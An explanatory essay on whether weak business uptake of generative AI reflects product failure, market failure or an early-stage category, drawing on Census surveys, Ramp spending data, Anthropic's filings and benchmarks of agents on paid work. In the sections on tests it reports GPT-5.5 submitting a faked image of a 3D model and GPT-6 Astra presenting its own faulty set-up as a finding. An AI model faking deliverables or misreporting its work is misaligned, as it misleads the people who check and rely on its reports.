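# Weak business uptake of generative AI: market failure or an early-stage product category

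## The competing explanations and how a firm decides to adopt

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material in response to instructions. Firms buy it as chatbots for general office work, as assistants inside programs they already own, as tools for writing software and, increasingly, as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) that business spending on deploying generative AI had reached $177 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, one of the largest sellers, so its estimate is probably not low.

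Many buyers do not know what they got for the money. The research company Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with at least $50 million in annual revenue. About 11% did not know what their own part of the business had spent on AI in 2025, yet 85% of the department heads planned to spend more in 2026. Business Quarter's *AI investment outpaces measurement of returns* (2026) reports that 16% of 2,001 business leaders surveyed in the UK and Ireland consistently tracked and reported the commercial results of their AI projects. The news site VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), which covers the computing platforms on which firms run AI, found that only 10% of enterprises had a return figure that their finance department had reviewed. Firms planning to buy a new platform lacked such a figure about as often (91%) as firms with no such plans (89%),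 so measured returns do not seem to drive the purchases.

Reported gains from AI are far more common for individuals than for companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, covered 1,719 people. Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as in 2025, although more of the organisations had since rolled AI out widely. Computing's *Corporate leaders question returns from heavy AI spending, research* reports similarly limited company gains from a survey by the accounting firm PwC, in which 56% of chief executives had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12% of respondents had seen both.

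Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" from AI (quoted in Peck, 2026, *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*). He bases this on flat revenue per worker and flat profit margins at large American companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. Flat margins are weaker evidence than they sound, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers, other costs also affect margins, and a small gain would not show in such an average. *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off*, published by The Information, also notes that a return on AI takes time to reach a company's income statement.

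"Uptake" covers how many firms use a product, how much they use it and whether they keep it, and these can diverge. Economists call the first breadth of use, or the extensive margin, and the second depth of use, or the intensive margin. Depth can be measured in hours, business functions, money per employee or tokens (the small chunks of text by which vendors meter AI). Breadth is already high among large firms. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026), which covers Menlo's estimates, reports that spending is growing faster than the number of paying organisations, as firms move from buying access for employees to paying for the work of agents. Total spending can rise steeply while most firms use little AI, if a few heavy users and popular uses account for most of it. By Menlo's estimates, coding tools and chatbots make up 76% of the $77.3 billion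 that businesses spend on AI applications.

### Two meanings of "market failure"

Economists use "market failure" to mean a market outcome that leaves worthwhile exchanges unmade, for example because buyers lack information or because a purchase affects third parties. In ordinary business talk, a product fails in the market when too few people buy it. A poor product that sells badly is not a market failure in the economic sense, because buyers looked at it and declined, which is how a market should work.

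Even a good product can face a market failure. In *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2023) studied a Costa Rican app for payments between individuals. Such an app becomes more useful as more people join, so each person has a reason to wait for the others. In their model, adoption rises gradually and the outcome falls short of the best one available, even though nobody has made a mistake and nothing is wrong with the app. It is much less clear that office AI has this property, since a firm can use a chatbot to draft letters whatever other firms do. But sales figures alone cannot distinguish a bad product from a good one held back by a market failure.

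### Three explanations

Product failure means that uptake is weak because the product is not worth its price, installation and staff time to most of its intended buyers. Product-market fit is the opposite condition, in which a definable group of buyers pays for the product, keeps it and uses more of it without heavy persuasion. A tool may have this fit among programmers but not among accountants.

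If weak uptake is a market failure, something in the market is stopping firms from making worthwhile purchases. For example, a firm that cannot tell a good tool from a bad one before paying may sensibly refuse both.

The remaining explanation is that generative AI is an early-stage product category, a new kind of product whose sellers and customers are still working out what it is for, what the standard design is, how to charge for it and who will buy it. On this view, a slow start is normal. Every technology has a diffusion lag, the time it takes to come into wide use after it becomes available. Atkin et al. (2014) cite a study in which most of 265 American cases took 15 to 30 years to spread. The lag may be even longer for a general-purpose technology, which has many uses, keeps improving and needs further inventions by its users. Electricity is the usual example, since factories took decades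 to benefit from it.

The users' part of the work is called complementary investment, which is spending on the new workflows, skills and organisation that a technology needs before it yields a return. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) offers some evidence that it matters for AI. Firms that had taken up remote work later invested in technical skills and in managers' capacity to coordinate, and firms with those capabilities were more likely to adopt generative AI. The study infers adoption from job advertisements that mention generative AI, which is an indirect measure. Complementary investment also explains the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first dips or stalls while firms make investments that the statistics miss, and then rises. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in firms, comes close to the early-stage view when it calls adoption "only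 the beginning of deployment".

The early-stage explanation is hard to refute at the time. Histories of diffusion mostly cover products that did spread. A product still in shallow use in its fourth year may eventually spread as electricity did, or it may fail, and nobody can tell which from the shallow use alone.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Product failure may explain weak uptake for one use and an early stage may explain it for another, and two firms may decline the same tool for different reasons. Often a single observation fits all three explanations. Peck reports that banks are holding back from large AI projects, partly for fear of being liable when a rogue agent spends a customer's money. If agents are that unreliable, the product is failing. If a given agent is safe enough but its maker has no credible way of proving it, a worthwhile sale does not happen, which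 is a market failure. If lawyers and insurers have not yet settled who pays for an agent's mistakes, the product category is at an early stage.

Weak uptake can also result from organisational failure, in which a firm does not make a worthwhile change because of internal conflicts or poor information. For example, a manager may have to approve a new workflow that would shrink their own department. This resembles a market failure, but the problem lies within the firm rather than in an exchange between separate parties.

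### Who needs to know

The explanations call for opposite actions from buyers. A firm should cancel tools that do not do the job, but if the tools are good and it has yet to reorganise around them, it should keep them and start reorganising. Some companies are already acting on a diagnosis. Peck quotes an executive recruiter who sees some of them replacing 20 to 30% of their leadership team over AI, which will not help if the tools are at fault.

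Vendors clearly prefer explanations that place the cause with the customer. Anthropic's filing to go public, as Peck reports, lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. Customers, however, have complained about the bills, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes one chief executive calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". If the category is young, a vendor mainly needs enough money to last until buyers catch up, but if the product is failing, the vendor has to improve it or charge less. Waiting for buyers is expensive. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue rose to $17 billion while its growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss. Its investors have to judge whether the missing revenue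 will come later or not at all.

Governments have the most reason to distinguish the two senses of market failure. The usual economic case for a subsidy or a rule is that worthwhile exchanges are not happening. If firms decline AI because it is unprofitable for them, a subsidy pays for use that is worth less than it costs. Published tests might do more good than money if firms decline because they cannot judge quality.

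### A rule for adopting

A firm's decision comes down to a short calculation. The firm should buy now if the yearly gain repays the cost of getting started soon enough, and if waiting would not pay better. The gain depends on the hours the product saves, less the hours staff spend checking and correcting its output, and on the licence fee. With hours and licence counted per person per month:

yearly gain = 12 × staff × [cost of an hour × (hours saved − hours checking) − licence]

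payback time in years = integration cost ÷ yearly gain

Integration cost is the one-off cost of connecting the product to the firm's data, software and security rules and of training the staff.

A hypothetical firm has 200 staff whose time costs $50 an hour. An AI assistant saves each of them 1.5 hours a month, but they spend half an hour of that checking its work. The licence costs $30 per person per month, and integration costs $100,000. The net hour saved is worth $50, which leaves $20 per person per month after the licence, or $48,000 a year across the firm. At that rate, the firm recovers the integration cost in about 25 months.

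That purchase is reasonable, but its margin is small. The licence alone costs as much as 36 minutes of each hour saved, so 24 more minutes of checking per person per month would wipe out the gain. If staff work 2,000 hours a year, the $48,000 gain is only about a quarter of one percent of the $20 million payroll, and the firm's finance director could truthfully report that AI had no visible effect on profit. Gains too small to find in the accounts can therefore explain part of the puzzle of late 2026 without a failure of any kind.

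Large firms seem willing to wait longer for payback than the hypothetical firm must. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (August 2026) describes them raising their AI spending despite a payback of five to six years. How long a firm can afford to wait depends on how long the integration work stays useful. A firm that had to redo it every two years would earn only $96,000 for each $100,000 it spent.

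The condition about waiting exists because a firm can cancel a licence but cannot recover what it spent on integration. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this asymmetry for a firm that can deploy now, wait or run a pilot. Deploying earns money at once but incurs the integration cost, and the installed system captures only a fraction of later improvements in AI. A firm that waits earns nothing for now, then sees how good the technology has become and buys only if the gain exceeds the integration cost, so its payoff never falls below zero. The option value of waiting is what a firm gains by postponing a purchase that is likely to become better, cheaper or less uncertain. A pilot costs a little and earns nothing directly, but it teaches the firm how to use the technology. Tewari shows that a pilot beats plain waiting exactly when that know-how is worth more than the pilot costs.

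The invented firm gives up $48,000 by waiting a year. If integration would cost $60,000 next year instead of $100,000, waiting saves $40,000, so the firm should buy now. If the cost would drop to $40,000, waiting saves $60,000, so the firm should wait, even though buying today would also be profitable. (Both comparisons run to the same end date and ignore interest.) Tewari's model leaves out competitors, and a firm that expects a rival to win its customers while it waits has less reason to delay.

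People who blame product failure dispute the terms inside the square brackets, arguing that the tools save too few hours, their output needs too much checking, or the licence costs too much for the benefit that remains. People who see generative AI as an early-stage category accept that those terms may look poor today but expect them to improve. They see the main obstacles as the integration cost, the additional complementary investment, and the option value of waiting. The rule also values every saved hour at the full $50, which is correct only if the firm puts the hour to good use, and that usually means reorganising work.

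Market failure can distort the decision through bad information, as when the product would save 1.5 hours but the buyer, unable to verify this, assumes half an hour. It can also arise because the rule omits the effect on other firms, which learn from an early adopter's successes and mistakes without paying for them. The $48,000 excludes that benefit, so a firm may rightly decline a purchase that would have been worthwhile for all the firms together. In an organisational failure, the calculation favours buying, but the firm does not act on it.

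## How much businesses use generative AI

Published estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from under a fifth to almost nine tenths, although researchers collected them within months of one another. Nearly all of them count AI of any kind, including older uses such as voice recognition, so they overstate the use of generative AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports a November 2025 survey of senior executives in which firms employing 78% of the American workforce used AI, but firms employing 54% used large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

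### The Census Bureau's survey

The lowest estimates come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses of every size. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six panels. A different panel gets the questionnaire every two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks for a year. The sample covers employers outside farming with receipts of at least $1,000. The bureau's main question about AI is whether the business used it in the last two weeks.

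Between November 2025 and February 2026 the bureau added a longer AI supplement to its survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. In the supplement's first months, up to January, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighted by number of employees, the figure is 32%, because large firms use AI more. Respondents expected the 18% to reach 22% within six months, which was about right.

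The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use among firms at 19.8% for the two weeks to 19 April, based on the survey that closed on 3 May. The consultancy Kent Applied has charted every survey since November 2025, and its *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share for all US employers at 24.6% for 21 September to 4 October 2026. Results vary between surveys, partly because consecutive surveys go to different panels. For example, the share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February. An average over six surveys, which includes each panel once, is steadier. It rose from about 18% at the start of Kent Applied's series to about 23% in early October.

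Larger firms generally use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated six-survey averages up to early October for each size of firm. Use averaged 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees and 33.5% among those with 100 to 249. It averaged 23.3% among firms with one to four employees, slightly higher than among those with five to nineteen. Use also varies by industry. In the spring, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) used AI, compared with about 14% in retail.

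The survey's main weakness is its 10% response rate. If the roughly 20,000 businesses that answer each round were a random sample, they would give an estimate of a share near 20% that is accurate to within about half a percentage point. But businesses that don't answer may differ from those that do in ways that weighting by size and sector cannot correct, and nobody knows in which direction. Firms that like new technology may be more willing to answer questions about it, or they may be too busy to respond.

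The person filling in the form may also not know whether the firm uses AI. Allen reports that 10 to 11% of respondents chose "do not know" in late 2025. Even if all of those firms used AI, the total share of firms using it would have stayed below 30%.

### Three wordings of one question

The Census Bureau has twice changed its question about business use of AI. From September 2023 it asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm whose staff used a chatbot only to draft emails could properly answer no. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share answering yes under this wording rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by late 2025.

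On 17 November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the measured share immediately rose to between 17% and 18%. Among firms with 250 or more employees, it had been about 12% in September 2025, and by February 2026 Willison's average for them was about 30%. Joining the two series makes use appear to almost double within weeks, but most of the jump came from the change in the question. The jump also varied too much across industries for a single correction factor. According to Allen, it was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, probably because factories had been using AI in the office and not on the production line.

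The third wording followed an executive order by President Trump that renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". Since 19 October 2026 the bureau has asked whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly AI. It also replaced technical examples, such as machine learning, with business uses, such as writing marketing material and code or answering customers. The odd name may discourage people from answering yes, but the familiar examples may remind them of something they do.

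The new wording seems to have had little effect on the total so far. Kent Applied shows 24.6% just before the change, 24.2% for the first period after it and 25.0% for the next, which ended on 1 November, and rightly plots the later figures as a separate line. But more respondents now seem unsure. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported on 3 December that 13.9% answered "do not know", and noted that nobody had established a link to the new name. Counting all of these firms as users would put the upper limit at about 39%.

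### Why other estimates are higher

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, measures AI adoption from its customers' payments rather than from surveys. It counts a customer as an adopter in any month when the customer paid for an AI product or service. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 55.9% of a pool of more than 85,000 American businesses were adopters in September 2026. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), puts the October figure at 56.8% in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

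Fewer businesses should pay for AI than use it, because many tools are free. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that Ramp's data also leave out AI features inside other software. Yet Ramp's figure for businesses paying for AI is more than twice the Census Bureau's figure for businesses using it in the same month, probably because Ramp's customers are unlike American businesses as a whole. The St. Louis Fed therefore goes too far when it writes that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI. Payment also does not prove that anybody used the product.

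Surveys of executives give the highest figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Firm Data on AI* that 69% of firms in four countries use AI. Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisation used it regularly in at least one function. By that measure, a multinational counts as an adopter if a single department uses AI regularly. According to Benaich, 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

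| Source | Population | What counts as use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census supplement (Bonney and colleagues) | US employers outside farming | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% of firms; 32% weighted by employment |
| Census main survey (Kent Applied) | US employers outside farming | As above | 21 Sept to 4 Oct 2026 | 24.6% of firms |
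| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Allen) | Senior executives at US firms | The firm uses AI | Nov 2025 | 78% weighted by employment |
| Real-Time Population Survey (Allen) | US individuals | The person uses generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41% of the workforce |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | Published Feb 2026 | 69% of firms |
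| McKinsey (Benaich) | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly nine in ten |
| Ramp (Benaich) | Ramp's US customers | A payment for AI in the month | Sept 2026 | 55.9% of customers |

Estimates of business AI use differ partly because some count every firm equally and others weight firms by employment. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of the workforce, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. If about 23% of firms with fewer than 50 employees use AI, and larger firms use it at the average rates Willison found for their size groups in autumn 2026, then about 23% of all firms use AI. Weighting the same rates by employment gives about 34%.

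Allen thinks the biggest reason the surveys disagree is probably that they differ in who they sample and in whether they count firms or workers. That seems to overstate how much these differences explain the gap between the Census Bureau's figure and the executives', which were 18% and 78% at the end of 2025. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points. Most of the gap must come from what respondents count as use and from who they are.

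Allen also suggests that firms may still read the Census Bureau's question as asking about significant use, which the original version was designed to capture, even though the wording is now broader. Executives may count any use, and may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. In the November 2025 survey, the largest group of executives (35%) personally used AI for up to an hour a week, which suggests that light use is common.

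Bonney and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Census data. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures are 41% and 32%. Some firms evidently do not count their employees' use of chatbots as the firm's own use of AI.

The choice of figure therefore depends on the purpose. About a quarter of American businesses used AI in a given fortnight in autumn 2026, which is the right figure for the typical firm. In late 2025, between a third and nearly four fifths of workers had an employer that used AI in some way, depending on how much an employer must use AI to be counted.

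### How much the adopters use it

The Census supplement covered 15 business functions, from finance to research and development. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. The other 43% of users, which used AI in four or more functions, made up about 8% of all American businesses in the winter of 2025–26.

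Employees' use was similarly narrow. In 65% of the firms where workers used generative AI, they used it for three or fewer kinds of task. Writing or editing was by far the most common use (85%), followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Two thirds of users said AI only helped people with existing tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with it, 71% had replaced only a small number.

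Firms that used AI more broadly also reported better business performance, but AI may not be the cause, since a thriving firm has more money and attention to spare for new tools. Only 2% of firms cut staff because of AI. Cuts were more common among firms that had put AI into more functions and invested in operations around it. Once the researchers accounted for those two factors, individual workers' use of AI had no clear link with cuts.

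In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of the workforce had used generative AI at work by November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Spending is much more unequal than use. Ramp's June 2026 report *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put monthly AI spending per employee at $11.38 for the median firm, $611 for the top tenth and $7,449 for the top hundredth. Ramp's figures for October were $16.32, $801 and $10,200.

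| Ramp customers | June report | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | +43% |
| Top tenth | $611 | $801 | +31% |
| Top hundredth | $7,449 | $10,200 | +37% |

Kharazian calls growth at the median firm and in the top 10% "relatively sluggish". That is true in dollars, since the median firm added about $5 a month per employee while the top 1% added about $2,750. In percentage terms, the median firm kept pace with the top 1%, although Ramp's customers change over time, so these may not be the same firms throughout. The median started so low that several more years of such growth would still leave it far behind.

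The hypothetical firm gives each of its 200 employees a $30 licence, so it spends nearly twice as much per employee as Ramp's median customer. If it spent at the median rate, it could buy fewer than 110 licences. If it spent at the level of the top 1%, its AI bill would be about $24.5 million a year, more than its $20 million payroll. Kharazian describes firms at that level as largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies, and estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue.

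Spending is also concentrated in engineering teams, which accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service and support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, the clearest sign in these data of a large use outside programming. Kharazian doubts that customer service use will enrich the leading vendors, because answering customers rarely requires their most expensive models.

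Because prices are falling fast, a firm whose AI bill is flat may be using far more AI than before. Among Ramp's customers, spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October, while the average price of a token fell 21% in a month. If the prices these customers paid fell by the same amount, they used over a quarter more tokens for almost the same money.

Ramp's data show little sign that agents running by themselves account for part of that growth. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, examined the days on which businesses used tokens. Agents working around the clock would push Sunday's share of weekly use towards one seventh, or about 14%. It was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and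 supervise most AI use during working hours. The pattern is good evidence against agents working unattended through the weekend, but weaker evidence about how much an agent does once started, because an employee can set off hours of work on a weekday with one instruction.

### What a vendor's revenue adds

Anthropic's accounts show demand from the seller's side. On 26 October the company filed its *Form S-1* (2026), an application to list its shares, and a week later it added its third-quarter results in an amendment. Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, about twelve times the $1.38 billion of a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. On that evidence, overall demand for AI is strong.

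Extra spending by established customers probably accounts for most of Anthropic's growth, which fits the concentration in Ramp's data. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, over 1,900 had passed $1 million, and about 250 had passed $10 million. Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900%, which means existing customers were paying about nine times what the same group had paid earlier, usually a year before.

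Nolan puts third-quarter revenue growth at 47%, down from 144% in the second quarter. A company can hardly keep more than doubling its revenue every three months, but the increase in dollars also shrank, from about $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

Price cuts explain little of this. Anthropic said that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%. Lower prices may also have encouraged some of the extra use.

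The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on Anthropic's products. Mowshowitz argues that its models had lost ground in practical quality to OpenAI's, that users disliked several releases, and that data retention rules made one of the best models harder to adopt. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that demand dips in the summer, and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If customers mainly switched to OpenAI, the slowdown reflects a shift in market share and is weak evidence about uptake.

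Ramp's October figures cast some doubt on that account. Although summer was over, spending on Anthropic's tokens barely grew, and OpenAI did only slightly better. Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in the month. The figures cover only American firms paying through one platform, so they may miss large contracts and sales abroad, and a single month is weak evidence. Still, they fit a general pause in spending better than a simple move from one vendor to another.

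### Which kinds of uptake are weak

Use is least common among small firms and in sectors such as retail. Most firms are small, so their low use keeps the national figure near a quarter. The evidence on large firms conflicts. In Census Bureau data, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff reported using AI, although the very largest firms in information, finance and professional services had already reached 50 to 60% in the winter of 2025–26. Executives report much higher figures. The Census figure for large firms is probably too low, since one person filling in a form for thousands of colleagues can easily miss a team that uses AI and may not count scattered use by individuals.

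Outside a small group of heavy users, almost all businesses that have adopted generative AI use it lightly. The typical adopter uses it in a few functions and, judging by Ramp's customers, spends less per employee each month than the price of a single licence. Engineering is the one function where use is heavy, and the leading vendors depend on it. Most firms could in principle use the same models in accounts, purchasing and production, but these functions have so far added little to the number of users or to spending.

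## Whether the products do the work firms need

An AI tool that drafts a report in a minute saves little time if a colleague then needs an hour to check the report for errors. At the hypothetical firm, the assistant saves each person 1.5 hours a month, but checking its output uses up half an hour of that.

If checking took a full hour, each employee would gain only half an hour a month. At $50 an hour, that is worth $300 a year, and the licence costs $360. The firm would lose $12,000 a year across all its employees even if integration were free, so a firm with these figures should not buy the tool. A firm whose staff cost more than $60 an hour, such as a law firm, might still buy the same mediocre tool, because the time saved would be worth more than the licence. A call centre with lower-paid staff would have no such reason to buy it.

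Most firms that use AI check its outputs. In a UK government survey reported in *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (Saxton, 2026), 81% of businesses using AI did so in 2026, compared with 84% in 2025, and 8% of medium-sized firms did no checking. The three-point fall could easily be due to chance, since only a minority of the firms in each year's sample used AI. Most of the firms interviewed afterwards had no written AI policy, so a "check" probably means anything from a careful review to a glance. Few firms are likely to know how many hours they spend checking.

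### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose a tool reads supplier invoices and gets 95 out of 100 right. Unless the firm knows which five are wrong, somebody has to look at all hundred. The firm can sensibly skip the check only when

error rate × cost of an unnoticed error < cost of one check

Spending five minutes checking an AI output costs $4.17 at $50 an hour. If 5% of outputs contain an error, the firm should keep checking them whenever an unnoticed error would cost more than about $83. A clumsy sentence in an internal email costs less than that, and a duplicate payment to a supplier usually costs more.

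Under this rule, better accuracy saves the firm little checking time until it passes a threshold, which differs from task to task. If an unnoticed error would cost $300, the firm has to check every document when the tool is 95% or 98% accurate, but can stop at 99%. A vendor can therefore improve its product a good deal without saving the customer much time. Products reach the threshold later on long tasks because errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time, if the errors are independent.

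Checking may also get slower as models improve, because each error could take longer to find even if there are fewer of them. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, rates Anthropic's latest model as close to expert level on most tasks done at a computer, but finds that it still falls well behind people on parts of many tasks. Mollick adds that simple errors and invented facts no longer explain these gaps, which makes them harder to describe. A reader can look up an invented court case in a minute, but it may take an expert to notice poor judgement in a polished analysis.

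### Tests on paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole projects, whereas most AI benchmarks consist of questions with known answers. Most of the projects are work that freelancers had already done for clients. They cover 23 of the categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis. For each project, the freelancer supplied the brief, the input files and the finished work, along with the time it took and the price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

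An agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three trained graders then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The majority decides, and the graders agreed about 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. These were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%. Graders marked 46% of the agents' deliverables as poor quality, 36% as incomplete and 18% as containing corrupted files (one deliverable could have several faults). Some agents submitted eight-second videos when the client had wanted eight minutes. Many failures occurred because agents couldn't check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. The agents did better at audio editing, logos, report writing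 and code for interactive charts.

The record has since risen quickly. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the index, puts it at 4.17% after Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and at 16.1% in July 2026, when Fable 5 led. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a firm's choice of product makes a large difference.

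Better models account for only part of the July increase. The agents in that round worked with a second AI that played a demanding client. This second AI opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Each project could use up to $150 of computing with Fable 5 and $50 with the other models. The second AI does some of the checking that the buyer would otherwise do.

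People still have to do the final check. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, tried replacing its human graders with AI ones. 新智元 reports that the AI graders put the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at almost three times its true level. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of the finished object, which graders could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. The length of a project also doesn't help much in deciding what to delegate. Tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI in programming, but this pattern did not hold across the index.

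A buyer can turn these success rates into money. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer only if the agent's work is unacceptable. Trying the agent pays when

success rate × freelancer's price > cost of the AI attempt + cost of checking it

The index's graders took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable, which would cost $9.50 at $50 an hour. For a project at the median price of $200, the rule gives these limits:

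| Best agent | When | Projects accepted | Most the AI attempt can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | Not worthwhile even if free |
| Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.17% | Not worthwhile even if free |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% | About $23 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | About $73 |

A year ago, then, checking the agents' work cost more than the work was worth, so even free agents would not have been worth using. That has changed for at least some projects. The limits in the table are somewhat generous, because the graders could compare the agents' work with a finished human version, which a real client would not have. A client who needed an hour for the check could afford only about $33 for Fable 5.2's attempt. Even with the quick check, an agent that spent its whole $150 allowance would have to succeed on about 80% of median-priced projects for the client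 to break even.

The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which make up much of office work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, research with Upwork published in November 2026, finds that freelance clients want AI in more kinds of project and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from that finding. If it is right, clients may be paying freelancers to do the work with AI, check it and take responsibility for the result.

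Employees often work from less complete instructions than a freelancer's brief. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's jobs. In an earlier test, reported in *How close is AI to taking my job*, the models failed every task because the researcher would not have wanted to use any of the results in practice. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a larger test in which six models worked on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders marked the results by hand against the requirements Epoch sets for its employees.

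*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it. A model can meet the easy requirements and miss the one that matters. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a fault in its own set-up, which would have misled a manager who read only the conclusion.

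The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The results understate the models' usefulness because the test leaves out work that models can already do.

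In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that again none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how a product will perform in a particular office. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason not to let them do the checking.

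Epoch is a small research organisation with demanding standards, and a firm that wants routine letters might be satisfied much sooner. Results are worse for tax advice, which is closer to ordinary professional work. Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents* describes 50 professional tax assignments in which agents had to search clients' records and spot problems the clients might have missed. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, with a pass defined as meeting 95% of the requirements. Surge sells data to AI developers, so it benefits from tests that show room for improvement, but a 95% threshold is reasonable for a tax return, where one wrong entry can bring a penalty.

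### Why programmers bought first

Programmers can often check AI's work without reading all of it. They can run the program and use automated tests to find out within minutes whether it still works as intended. If something breaks later, they can restore the previous version. The tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, but they make checking quick enough that even an unreliable tool is worth using. Accountants and lawyers have no equivalent way to test their work. This difference probably explains much of why engineering teams dominate business spending on AI. Programmers are also well paid, so each hour saved is worth more, and many of them choose their own tools.

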